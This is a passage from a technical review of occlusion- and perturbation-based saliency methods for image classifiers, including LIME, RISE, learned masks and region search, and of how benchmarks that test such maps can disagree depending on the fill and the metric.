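LIME avoids listing all the sets by fitting a simple model to a sample of them. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe it for any classifier, with these steps for images:

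1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Switch random subsets of them off by painting them grey.
3. Run each altered image through the network and record the probability of one class.
4. Give each altered image z a weight, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original x. Images closer to the original count for more.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability from which superpixels are on.

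The fit minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − b₀ − Σ bᵢzᵢ]²

where f(z) is the network's output and zᵢ is 1 if superpixel i is on and 0 if it is off. The map shows the coefficients bᵢ. To keep it readable, Ribeiro and colleagues first select a limited number of superpixels, ten in their photograph example, and fit coefficients only for those.

A coefficient estimates how much switching on a superpixel raises the score, but the estimate depends on which maskings get the most weight. Covert and colleagues show that the same linear fit, without the step that limits the number of regions, can reproduce several other methods if the weights π are changed. The table applies their result to three regions and a logit that is either 0 or 10.

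| Images that count in the fit | Method it reproduces | Three dogs, any one enough | Three parts, all required |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original, and those with one region hidden | Occlusion | 0 each | 10 each |
| All, equally | Banzhaf value | 2.5 each | 2.5 each |
| All, with Shapley weights | Shapley value | 3.3 each | 3.3 each |
| The fully hidden one, and those with one region visible | Each region alone | 10 each | 0 each |

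The Banzhaf value is a relative of the Shapley value that averages a region's contribution over all sets equally. Its values don't have to add up to the total. The Shapley weights are

π(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|)]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. They are infinite for the fully visible and fully hidden images, which forces the fit to match both exactly. LIME's own weights are a rule of thumb, and Lundberg and Lee point out that they don't produce Shapley values. Making σ smaller moves the coefficients towards the occlusion row, so a setting that few readers of the map will ever see can change which regions look important.

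A linear model also fits the two-dog photograph badly. Fitted with equal weight on all four maskings, it predicts a logit of 12.5 with both dogs visible and 2.5 with neither, but the true values are 10 and 0. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a strongly nonlinear network may have no faithful linear explanation, and suggest measuring the error of the fit and showing it to the user. This is useful because a large error is a sign that regions interact, which the coefficients alone don't show.

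If a superpixel contains both a dog's ear and the fence behind it, the map can't separate their effects. Some evidence also doesn't belong to any region. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", which no pattern of switched-off superpixels could explain.

Because the maskings are random, a second run also gives somewhat different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that the sources of uncertainty in LIME should not be overlooked. More samples help, but they take longer to run. Ribeiro and colleagues took about ten minutes to explain one prediction of the Inception network.

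### RISE averages random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, drop both the superpixels and the linear fit. They define the importance of a pixel p as the average score over random masks that leave it visible:

A(p) = average of f(x ⊙ M) given M(p) = 1

Here M is a mask with 1 for visible and 0 for hidden, and ⊙ multiplies the image by it pixel by pixel. They estimate this from N masks with

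A(p) ≈ [1 / (N × E(M))] × Σ f(x ⊙ Mₖ) × Mₖ(p)

where E(M) is the average value of the masks, 0.5 in their experiments. In other words, the map is a sum of the masks, each weighted by the score it produced.

Petsiuk and colleagues make each mask by filling a 7×7 grid with random zeros and ones, enlarging it smoothly to 256×256 pixels, and cutting out a 224×224 piece at a random position. They use a coarse grid because hiding every pixel independently would create a fine speckle that could disturb the network. The smooth enlargement makes the masks fade gradually from visible to hidden, and the random shifts prevent the grid from showing in the map.

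For example, a network assigned some probability to the label "cow" for a photograph of several sheep, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

The numbers on a RISE map are easy to misread because an irrelevant region doesn't score zero. In the two-dog photograph, each dog scores 10, since the logit is always 10 when that dog is visible. A patch of grass scores 7.5, the average over all four combinations of dogs. For the bicycle, a wheel scores 5 and the grass 2.5. Only the difference from the grass matters, and it is 2.5 in both cases, half the Banzhaf value. If RISE used every possible mask, it would rank regions in the same order as the Banzhaf value and, like that value, wouldn't distinguish the dogs from the wheels.

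RISE needs only the network's inputs and outputs, but it has to run the network on thousands of masked copies of the image, 4,000 for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. Even then the maps can be noisy, especially if the objects in a photograph vary in size. With 4,000 masks, about 2,000 leave a given pixel visible. If the score varies between masks with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average score for that pixel has a standard error of about 0.007. Halving this error takes four times as many masks.

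The formula adds some noise of its own because it divides by the expected number of masks that show a pixel, not the actual number. With all-or-nothing masks, a pixel shown by 2,032 masks instead of the expected 2,000 gets a score about 1.6% too high. That count is only one standard deviation above the expected number, so errors of this size are common. Dividing by the actual count removes the error and has no downside.

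### The number of masks and the choice of formula

In their own tests on ResNet-50, Petsiuk and colleagues report better deletion scores for RISE than for a sliding patch or LIME. These scores measure how quickly the class probability falls as the top-ranked pixels are removed. But RISE used 8,000 masks, LIME used 1,000, and the sliding patch used 441 positions, so RISE's better scores could be due to the method, the extra passes, or both.

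Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, separated them by combining different ways of dividing the image, choosing masks and calculating the map into more than 300 procedures. They ran these on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, which took close to a billion forward passes. Their score is the average probability of the class when the least important pixels are covered first, minus the average when the most important are covered first. It is measured in percentage points, and higher is better.

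| Masks | Passes | RISE formula | LIME formula | SHAP formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One region hidden at a time | up to 50 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| One region visible at a time | up to 50 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Random | 50 | 16.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Random | 400 | 22.9 | 24.1 | 22.3 |
| Random | 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.6 | 25.8 | 24.0 |

With enough masks, the three formulas are within two points of each other. Moving from single regions to 400 random masks gains about ten points, and the next few thousand masks add only two or three. Pihlgren and Främling conclude that how the image is divided and whether the map varies smoothly from pixel to pixel matter more than the formula each method is named after.

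LIME and SHAP probably did poorly with 50 random masks because they had as many unknowns as measurements. An image with 49 regions requires 49 coefficients and a constant, so the fitted model can match all 50 measurements exactly, including their noise. RISE's plain average doesn't have this problem, which makes it the safer choice when only a few passes are available.

### Learning one mask

Instead of averaging thousands of random masks, an experimenter can look for one that has a large effect. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, treat the mask m as a set of adjustable numbers between 0 (hidden) and 1 (visible) and improve it by gradient descent. In the version they call the deletion game, they look for the smallest hidden area that destroys the score:

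minimise λ × (hidden area) + f(x masked by m)

In the preservation game, they look for the smallest visible area that keeps the score high:

minimise λ × (visible area) − f(x masked by m)

The constant λ sets the price of each extra pixel. The two games give different answers for the dogs and the wheels:

| | Two dogs, either enough | Two wheels, both required |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion game hides | Both dogs | One wheel |
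| Preservation game keeps | One dog | Both wheels |

Playing both games therefore distinguishes two cases that Shapley values treat alike. Playing only one can mislead, since the right dog may be relevant even if the mask keeps only the left one. Covert and colleagues raise the same concern about methods that select a set of regions, which may pick just one of several regions that carry the same information.

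A more serious problem is that the mask can become an adversarial pattern, a specially shaped change that makes the network fail without removing the evidence. When Fong and Vedaldi optimised masks without restrictions, one mask formed swirls along the rim of a cup. In another photograph, the mask should have deleted a pole but instead put sharp-edged marks in the sky. Both masks lowered the score, so they counted as good solutions under the formula. A sliding square is less prone to this problem because the experimenter fixes its shape in advance and changes only its position.

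Fong and Vedaldi's remedy is to make such patterns hard to draw. They learn a mask of only 28×28 values, enlarge and blur it, penalise abrupt changes between neighbouring values, and shift the image by a few random pixels at each step so that the mask can't rely on exact positions. They also prefer blur as the fill, because constant colours and noise produce sharp contrasts more easily. The full objective is

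minimise λ₁ Σ (1 − m(p)) + λ₂ Σ |∇m(p)|³ + average of f over the random shifts

where ∇m(p) is the change in the mask around position p.

To check the results, they simplified the learned masks into plain shapes and used them to hide parts of 5,000 images with blur, a constant colour and noise. The class score dropped quickly with all three, although the masks had been trained only with blur. This is decent evidence that most of the masks covered regions the network uses to recognise the class, since an adversarial pattern would probably stop working after changes to both the mask's shape and the way of hiding the region.

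For a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask hid a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Covering each by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more. Fong and Vedaldi looked at some of the training images for that class and found that spoons seemed more common than jars.

The method takes 300 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass, which is far fewer passes than RISE needs. But the backward pass requires access to the network's gradients. Fong and Vedaldi report that the maps are poor for very small objects, which they attribute to the penalties on area and roughness. Because the method minimises the target class's probability, the mask can lower it by raising a rival class's logit, without changing the evidence for the target class.

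### Fixing the area in advance

The area penalty λ has no natural value, and changing it can change the explanation for the same network. Suppose hiding 5% of an image lowers the probability to 0.4, and hiding 20% lowers it to 0.1. With a penalty of 0.01 per percentage point of area, the small mask's total is 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45 and the large one's is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the large mask is chosen for its lower total. With a penalty of 0.03, the totals are 0.55 and 0.7, so the small mask is chosen.

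Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, remove this choice by fixing the visible area and asking which mask of that size gives the highest score:

m(a) = the smooth mask with area a that maximises f(x masked by m)

They repeat this for areas of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the image, and report the smallest area at which the score reaches the complete image's score.

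To hold the mask's area constant during gradient descent, the program sorts the mask's values at each step and compares them with a list that has the right number of zeros followed by the right number of ones. For a mask of four pixels with a target area of 50%, the list is 0, 0, 1, 1. If the sorted values are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, the penalty is the sum of the squared differences, 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.22. The program multiplies this penalty by a very large constant, which pushes the mask towards the right area and towards values of exactly 0 or 1.

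A mask showing 5% of an elephant image revealed mainly a tusk, and larger masks added more of the animal. For 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the score rose steadily with the area shown until it matched the score for the complete image. In a photograph of a porcupine, the best 15% of the image scored higher than the whole, either because the rest contained evidence against "porcupine" or because the mask's outline helped.

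Each area takes 1,600 steps, so six areas take 9,600 forward and backward passes, many more than the earlier method needs. Fong and colleagues interpret the final mask as proof that no smaller one would do. This would be true if the search always found the best mask, but gradient descent can get stuck and the program tries only six areas, so a mask that works at 20% doesn't rule out a better one at 12%. Because the usual version is a preservation game, it still keeps only one of the two dogs.

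### Searching for sets of regions

Work from 2026 returns to searching without gradients, so the search can also be used on networks that only accept images and return scores. A common approach, greedy search, divides the image into regions and starts with all of them hidden. It reveals each one in turn, keeps the one that raises the score most, and repeats with the rest. Ranking 64 regions this way requires testing 64 + 63 + ... + 1 = 2,080 sets.

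Greedy search can miss the best pair of regions when the effect of hiding one depends on which others are hidden. Suppose region A scores 4 alone, and B and C each score 3 alone. A with either of the others scores 6, but B and C together score 10. The search picks A first, so it ends up with a pair that scores 6.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, propose two ways round this. The first, CoPAIR, merges neighbouring regions into larger groups, tests the groups singly and in pairs, and starts the greedy search from the best combination. The second, TRACE, looks directly for the best set of k regions:

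1. Draw many random sets of k regions, with every region equally likely at first.
2. Measure the score with only each set visible, and keep the best-scoring sets.
3. Make the regions that occur often in those sets more likely in the next draw.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds and return the best set found.

In the example above, B and C would often appear together among the best pairs, and the search would soon concentrate on them. The user can stop there or continue with greedy search to rank the remaining regions. The table shows the results for ResNet-101 on photographs it classifies correctly. The first score is the average class score as regions appear in ranked order, and the second is the average as they disappear in that order.

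| Search | Regions appear (higher is better) | Regions disappear (lower is better) | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.841 | 0.130 | 4,080 |
| CoPAIR, then greedy | 0.839 | 0.145 | 3,650 |
| TRACE, then greedy | 0.848 | 0.142 | 3,730 |

Starting with TRACE saves about 9% of the passes and slightly improves the first score, but worsens the second. With CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer trained on images and captions, the first score improved more, from 0.843 to 0.868. Gu and colleagues emphasise the first score, which the search optimises because TRACE scores each set only by its effect when visible. A set with one of the two dogs restores the label immediately, but hiding that set leaves the other dog in view. Gu and colleagues also describe a combined score that tests the hidden version too, which takes twice as much computation per set.

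They also applied single TRACE masks to two models that answer questions about images, correcting 255 of 270 wrong answers in one and 288 of 300 in the other. The result is useful for repairing answers but is weaker evidence about why the models went wrong, because a search through many masks may find one that changes the answer for an incidental reason. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that TRACE requires the user to choose k in advance and that its results vary a little between runs.

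### Gigapixel images

All these methods work poorly on microscope slides, which can be 100,000 pixels wide. Covering a square slide of that size with non-overlapping 224-pixel patches takes about 199,000 passes. RISE's 7×7 grid avoids making so many passes, but each of its cells would be about 14,000 pixels wide, which is too coarse to locate a small tumour.

Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, spend the passes only where they seem to be needed. Their method, WaFR, works as follows on images larger than the network's usual input:

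1. Divide the image into a 4×4 grid and hide each square in turn, using coarse block averages as the fill.
2. Keep every square whose effect on the score is more than a quarter of the largest effect at that level.
3. Split each of these into four and hide the quarters in turn.
4. Repeat down to squares 8 pixels wide, or one 224-pixel patch on a slide.
5. Use 127 random masks and a linear fit, as in LIME, to rank the areas that the search left unsplit.

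If the search splits at most k squares at each of ℓ levels, its cost is at most

17 + 4kℓ

forward passes, where the 17 are the original image and the first 16 squares. An image 8,192 pixels wide has 8 levels. With one small target and k = 1, the search takes at most 49 passes, and the random masks bring the total to 176. Ordinary occlusion with 8-pixel patches would take over a million. Doubling the width of the image adds one more level, or four passes.

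Danese and colleagues first tested this on artificial images with one known target. At 8,192 pixels, WaFR used about 190 to 220 passes on average, and its brightest point was on the target at least 99.5% of the time. For methods whose masks grow with the image, the brightest point was on the target at most 7% of the time.

On real slides of lymph nodes, 26,880 to 110,848 pixels on a side, it needed a median of 176 passes. The passes listed in the table are for a single slide used for timing. Each map's score measures how well it separated tumour patches from nearby healthy ones, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

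| Method | Separation of tumour | Passes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaFR | 0.949 | 458 | 6.3 seconds |
| h-Shap, which calculates Shapley values for quarters of a region | 0.922 | 27,968 | 255 seconds |
| Occlusion with large patches | 0.625 | 50 | 0.6 seconds |

The difference between WaFR and h-Shap in the first column isn't statistically significant, so the clear advantage is in the number of passes. An earlier hierarchical method, HiPe, took a median of 54,726 passes without a limit and failed to finish four of the 20 slides. Grad-CAM, which uses the network's gradients and internal activations, located tumours better than WaFR, so anyone with access to those may not need the search.

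The search still chooses which squares to split by hiding them one at a time, so it has the same problem as with the two dogs. If a slide has two tumours in different squares and either is enough for the diagnosis, hiding just one has little effect. The search always splits the square with the largest effect, however small that is, so it may examine healthy tissue in great detail. The random masks can hide both tumours together, but their grid is only 16×16, with squares up to about 7,000 pixels wide on the largest slides.

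Danese and colleagues acknowledge that their search may miss redundant or interacting regions. They tested it on images with up to 16 targets and found at least 95% of the targets, but their classifier adds up the evidence from each one, so hiding any target always lowers the score. The test therefore doesn't cover redundant or interacting regions. A pathologist who wants to rule out a second tumour could hide everything the first search found and run it again.

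## Testing whether an occlusion map reflects the classifier

The patch size, the fill and the choice of masks can all change an occlusion map, so users need a way to tell whether a map is good. "Good" can mean that the map marks the regions the classifier depends on, that it marks the object a person would point to, or that it helps someone with a task such as spotting a faulty classifier. The first two meanings conflict if a network recognises penguins by the ice around them, because a map that correctly highlights the ice will fail any test of whether it marks the penguin.

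Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, produced such a failure deliberately. They trained a linear classifier on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each class score in a linear classifier is a sum of pixels times weights, so anyone can read off the exact contribution of each pixel. In every test image, the pixel with the largest contribution lay inside the box around the digit. Then they changed the weights of the top left pixel so that it contributed most to every class. Accuracy stayed at 79.51%, because all the class scores rose equally, but the share of maps whose strongest pixel was on the digit fell from 100% to 0%. The maps were still exact. (A pixel that raises every score equally has no influence on which class wins, so the example works for logits but wouldn't for probabilities.)

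### Deletion and insertion curves

To test a map against the classifier, researchers usually hide regions in the order the map ranks them and record the class probability at each step. The plot of these probabilities is the deletion curve, and some papers call the procedure pixel flipping. If the map has found the regions that matter, the curve should drop early. The deletion score is the curve's average height:

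deletion = (1/N) Σ f(x with the top k regions hidden), for k from 1 to N

Here f is the class probability and N is the number of regions. A lower score is better. For the insertion score, the regions are revealed in the same order, starting from a blank image, so a higher score is better.

Suppose a photograph of a dog has four regions, and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.90. Map A ranks the regions head, body, grass, sky. Map B ranks them grass, head, body, sky.

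| Regions hidden or revealed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A, deletion | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Map B, deletion | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Map A, insertion | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Map B, insertion | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.59 |

Map A scores better on both. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learn to Rank* that these scores depend only on the order of the regions, so a map that gives the head nearly all the credit scores the same as one that gives it only slightly more than the body.

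The shape of the curve can be as informative as its average. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) tested occlusion, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and integrated gradients on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using simple inpainting as the fill. LRP passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients on the way from a blank image to the photograph. Its curve had by far the steepest initial drop but then flattened. The review connects this to adversarial examples, which change the output without removing much evidence, and notes that occlusion and LRP avoided them.

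### A test that hides pixels too

Deletion and insertion have the same missingness bias as occlusion, because they also replace the hidden pixels with something. Suppose that in the dog photograph, a different fill turns the grass into a hard-edged black frame that the network mistakes for a picture frame. Hiding the grass now lowers "dog" to 0.20. If the next three values for map B are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.00, its deletion score is 0.09, which beats map A's 0.14 even though the network still recognises the dog by its head.

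The shape of the hidden area also matters. Wang and Wang hid pixels of ImageNet photographs from VGG-16 and found that a random order lowered the score faster than the order from Grad-CAM. A random map contains no information about the network, so it probably succeeded because scattered holes damage every part of the picture at once, whereas following Grad-CAM's smooth maps removes one compact area at a time.

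An occlusion map has a built-in advantage at the start of the curve if the test hides the same regions with the same fill. The first step then repeats the occlusion measurement, so no other map can produce a larger first drop. Another map can do better only at later steps, when the effect of hiding a region depends on which regions are already hidden.

In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) trained a ResNet-18 together with a second network that draws a mask for each image. They compared those masks with occlusion maps of the same classifier on 500 ImageNet photographs. Occlusion's curves were steeper at first, but the learned masks overtook them after about 20% of the pixels. On a scale of 0 to 100, the deletion scores were 18.66 for occlusion and 16.01 for the masks, while the insertion scores were practically tied at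 57.20 and 57.46. The test favours the masks, because its fill was the same image-matched noise used behind the masks when training the classifier.

Schinagl and colleagues trained a network to draw maps that do well on deletion and insertion. Its maps for a ViT-B/16 transformer scored 0.138 on deletion and 0.611 on insertion, averaged over black, grey and blurred fills. Three extra steps of optimisation on each image brought the scores to about 0.12 and 0.65. TIS, a method that removes subsets of a transformer's tokens, scored 0.142 and 0.638 without being trained for these tests.

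A good score is weaker evidence when the method was built to achieve it. Schinagl and colleagues report gains on other measures too, but they acknowledge that deletion and insertion are only proxies for quality. They had to train on whole regions because optimising single pixels would have let the maps exploit weaknesses of the particular network.

### How the fill reorders a benchmark

The choice of fill can determine which method scores best. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, ran a deletion test on MNIST twice, filling with random noise the first time and blur the second. Lower scores are better. A saliency map shows the size of the gradient at each pixel, and Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values with a linear fit.

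| Map | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |

Changing the fill moves LRP from last to first in the ranking. Both fills are common in published work, so a researcher could report either result without breaking any convention. Wickstrøm and colleagues show how to exploit this by searching the accepted settings for the one that most favours a chosen method over the others. They propose ranking the methods under many settings and combining the ranks.

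Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how widespread the problem is. They combined five fills, four numbers of regions and two versions of ResNet-50 into 40 tests, and used each to rank the same gradient-based and LRP maps on 100 ImageNet photographs. The tests gave 17 different rankings when the most important regions were removed first, and 23 when the least important were removed first, an order in which a good map should keep the probability high. In one comparison of three methods, integrated gradients came first when the fill was content from other photographs and last when a diffusion model inpainted the regions. With the opposite order of removal, it came last with content from other photographs and first with inpainting.

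They trace much of this to how fast the probability falls when regions disappear at random. Let r be the average height of that random curve. If a harsh fill makes r equal to 0.1, a perfect map can beat a random one by at most 0.1 when the most important regions go first, but by up to 0.9 when the least important go first. With a gentle fill and an r of 0.7, the limits are 0.7 and 0.3. Each test is informative only with certain fills. Adding the two gains cancels r:

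(r − average with most important first) + (average with least important first − r)

The remaining measure is the difference between the two averages, which Pihlgren and Främling also used as their score. With this measure, the 40 tests produced just 7 distinct rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring methods near the bottom.

This is a real improvement in consistency, but consistent tests can still share a bias, since both halves of the measure hide pixels. Here are the scores for a ResNet-50 with 25 regions and simple inpainting as the test's fill, where a random map would score zero:

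| Map | Score |
|---|---|
| Shapley values, same fill as the test | 0.47 |
| Shapley values, average-colour fill | 0.40 |
| LRP | 0.35 |
| Occlusion, one region hidden at a time | 0.33 |
| One region visible at a time | 0.25 |
| Saliency | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 |

Occlusion does fairly well here, just behind LRP, which needs only one backward pass. Shapley values lose 0.07 when their fill doesn't match the test's, but they still beat every other method, so the matching fill can't be the only reason they beat occlusion. Their advantage is consistent with the earlier examples with dogs and wheels, where hiding one region at a time missed the effects of hiding several.

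### Retraining after removal

Remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, is meant to avoid testing a network on images unlike those it was trained on. The experimenter hides the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch on the result, and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls a lot, the hidden pixels presumably held useful information. Each combination of method and share of pixels removed needs a new network, so testing ten methods at five levels takes 50 training runs.

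The new network is trained on images with holes, so the holes are not unfamiliar input, but it can also learn to identify the class from their shapes. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) separates the information in the remaining pixel values from the information in the mask. If a map covers every ball with a round hole and every snake with a long one, the new network can tell balls from snakes by the holes. Its accuracy stays high, so the map gets a bad score because it traced the objects well.

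Even without this leak, ROAR evaluates a different model from the one the map describes. Suppose the original network recognises dogs only by their heads, and an accurate map marks all the heads for removal. A network trained on the headless dogs will learn to use bodies and may be almost as accurate. Its accuracy would show that the photographs contain other evidence, which the original network never used. ROAR is therefore better at measuring how much information a map removes from a dataset than at checking an explanation of a particular classifier.

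A variant that needs less compute trains one network on images with a single patch deleted, then checks whether the patches with the highest map values cause the largest drops when deleted. The position of the deleted patch doesn't depend on the image, so it can't indicate the class. The result still applies only to networks trained this way.

### Tests with a known answer

Another approach is to test the map in a case where the experimenter knows what it should show. The simplest way is to replace the network's weights with random ones and draw the map again. A map that hardly changes can't depend on what the network learned. The deconvnet and some gradient-based methods fail this test because they mostly trace edges in the photograph.

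Occlusion maps should pass this test more easily, because each value is a change in the network's own output, but they can still mislead in two ways. First, an untrained network's logit might change by only 0.02 wherever the patch goes, but software that stretches each map to the full colour range will turn those changes into a vivid picture. Comparing the maps on a common scale avoids this problem. Second, the picture may resemble the object, since a grey patch changes more pixel values on a bright dog than on a dull lawn. Repeating the test with a different fill for the patch helps with this.

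A map of an untrained network shouldn't highlight the object, even when the network classifies the image correctly, because the network hasn't learned to recognise objects. Wang and Wang made changes to ImageNet photographs that were too small for people to notice but pushed untrained networks towards the correct labels. An untrained AlexNet then classified 64.7% of the images correctly, and an untrained VGG-16 almost 100%, compared with 72.2% for a trained VGG-16 on the original photographs. Grad-CAM's maps of the untrained VGG-16 didn't consistently highlight the objects, and a test based on the object's position would give Grad-CAM a low score for that.

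A more specific test is to plant a shortcut in the training data. An experimenter can stamp a small red square on every training photograph of a cat, then check that adding the square to photographs of other animals makes the network call them cats. This shows, without using any map, that the network relies on the square, so a good map should mark it.

Whether occlusion finds the shortcut depends on what else the network learned. If the network uses only the square, covering it removes all the evidence, and the map will show the square clearly. If either the square or the cat is enough for the network, as with the two dogs, covering the square changes nothing and the map can be blank there. This is a serious weakness because real shortcuts usually appear together with the object. A shortcut spread over the whole image, such as a slight blur or colour cast, is even harder to find because no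 patch can remove it.

Synthetic images allow better control over what is removed. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) created a dataset of artificial birds with removable parts. To measure how much a network depends on the beak, they can produce the same bird without one, leaving no grey square in the image, and compare the network's outputs. They can then check the map's value for the beak against the measured effect. Danese and colleagues instead used artificial images with one known target to test whether a map highlights the right location.

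A simpler test joins photographs of different classes into a mosaic and scores the map by the share of positive attribution that falls on photographs of the chosen class. This assumes that all the evidence for "cat", for example, is in the cat photographs. If the network mistakes a cushion in another photograph for a cat, an accurate map will highlight the cushion and score lower as a result.

### Convolutional networks and transformers in 2026

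Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 methods, including occlusion, RISE and LIME, on eight networks. One network was convolutional and the rest were transformers or hybrids of the two. They used the same 1,000 images from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlines of the objects.

The pointing score in the table is the share of images in which the map's strongest pixel falls inside the box around the object. Choosing a pixel at random would score about 0.61 because the boxes are large. The faithfulness estimate measures how well the map's values agree with the change in output when groups of pixels are altered. Higher values are better for both measures.

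| Network | Pointing: occlusion | Pointing: RISE | Pointing: Grad-CAM | Faithfulness: occlusion | Faithfulness: RISE | Faithfulness: Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.160 | 0.170 | 0.229 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.079 | 0.089 | 0.013 |
| Swin-B | 0.78 | 0.68 | 1.00 | −0.045 | 0.027 | 0.052 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.153 | 0.065 | −0.093 |
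| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.234 | 0.243 | 0.149 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.057 | 0.151 | 0.114 |

Occlusion was better than RISE at pointing on seven of the eight networks, but RISE had the higher faithfulness estimate on six. Both were better at pointing than Grad-CAM on the two EfficientViT networks, whose attention mechanism seems to spread information too evenly for Grad-CAM to locate the object. Occlusion ranked second of 13 in faithfulness on ViT-B/16, behind RISE, but its faithfulness estimate on Swin-B was negative.

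The rankings transferred poorly between networks. For pointing, the correlation between two networks' rankings averaged 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. It was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2.

Some of the measures showed no clear difference between the methods. On a second faithfulness measure, for example, the methods' averages ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, while scores for individual images varied by about 0.23. The differences in the faithfulness estimate just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055), so RISE's lead over occlusion is tentative. RISE was clearly strong on stability, meaning that its maps changed little when the researchers slightly altered the input, and it ranked best overall. That may be partly because its maps are diffuse, and a nearly flat map has little detail that could change.

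The benchmark is also somewhat unfair to occlusion. Nishankar and colleagues took the absolute value of every map before scoring, so a region that lowers the class score when visible counts the same as one that supports the class. Occlusion maps contain both kinds of region, while RISE's weighted sums of masks are never negative, so taking absolute values probably hurts occlusion's results more than RISE's.

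The pointing test is also lenient. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on it, but when Nishankar and colleagues measured how much of each map fell within the object's exact outline, Grad-CAM scored only 0.51 on Swin-B and 0.60 on MaxViT-S. They ran this stricter test only on gradient-based methods and the Grad-CAM family, so it is unclear how occlusion and RISE would have done. Occlusion was by far the slowest method, taking 11.0 seconds per image compared with 0.67 for RISE.

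Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, found an even sharper reversal for RISE. They compared it with Grad-CAM on three networks, and on ViT-Tiny with attention rollout, which follows the attention between patches through a transformer's layers. One dataset, WM-811K, contains maps of defects on semiconductor wafers, in nine classes. The other, MVTec AD, has photographs of products and materials, which the networks sorted into good and defective. These are the deletion scores, with pixels set to zero:

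| Network | Wafers: Grad-CAM or rollout | Wafers: RISE | Products: Grad-CAM or rollout | Products: RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with attention modules | 0.486 | 0.091 | 0.413 | 0.886 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.130 | 0.671 | 0.938 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.432 | 0.096 | 0.509 | 0.709 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.093 | 0.770 | 0.656 |

RISE won easily on all four networks with wafers but lost on three of the four with products. Finer masks didn't solve the problem. I suspect the fill value is the cause. On a wafer map, zero means background, so setting a pixel to zero removes a defect. In a photograph of a metal nut, zero is black, so masking leaves dark patches that a network trained to find damage could easily classify as defects. Nearly all of RISE's masked images would then score highly for "defective", whether or not the real defect was visible, and the map would be mostly noise.

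The product results depend on the metric too. Jia and colleagues also measured how well each map overlapped the true outline of the defect. On all four networks, the method with the better deletion score had the worse overlap. For ResNet-18, RISE had a much worse deletion score but better overlap, 0.165 to 0.133. For ViT-Tiny, it had the better deletion score but worse overlap, 0.116 to 0.244. The method with the better insertion score also had the worse deletion score on three of the four networks. The metrics clearly give different rankings, but these figures come from 200 defective images and one training run per network, so the small differences may not replicate.

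Jia and colleagues repeated the deletion test on the wafers for Grad-CAM and rollout, blurring pixels instead of setting them to zero. ViT-Tiny's score went from 0.221, the best of the four, to 0.693, and ResNet-18 then had the best score, 0.559. The researchers didn't repeat the test for RISE, whose masks set pixels to zero as the original test does. RISE's large lead on the wafers may therefore depend partly on that match.

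### Comparing maps with human gaze

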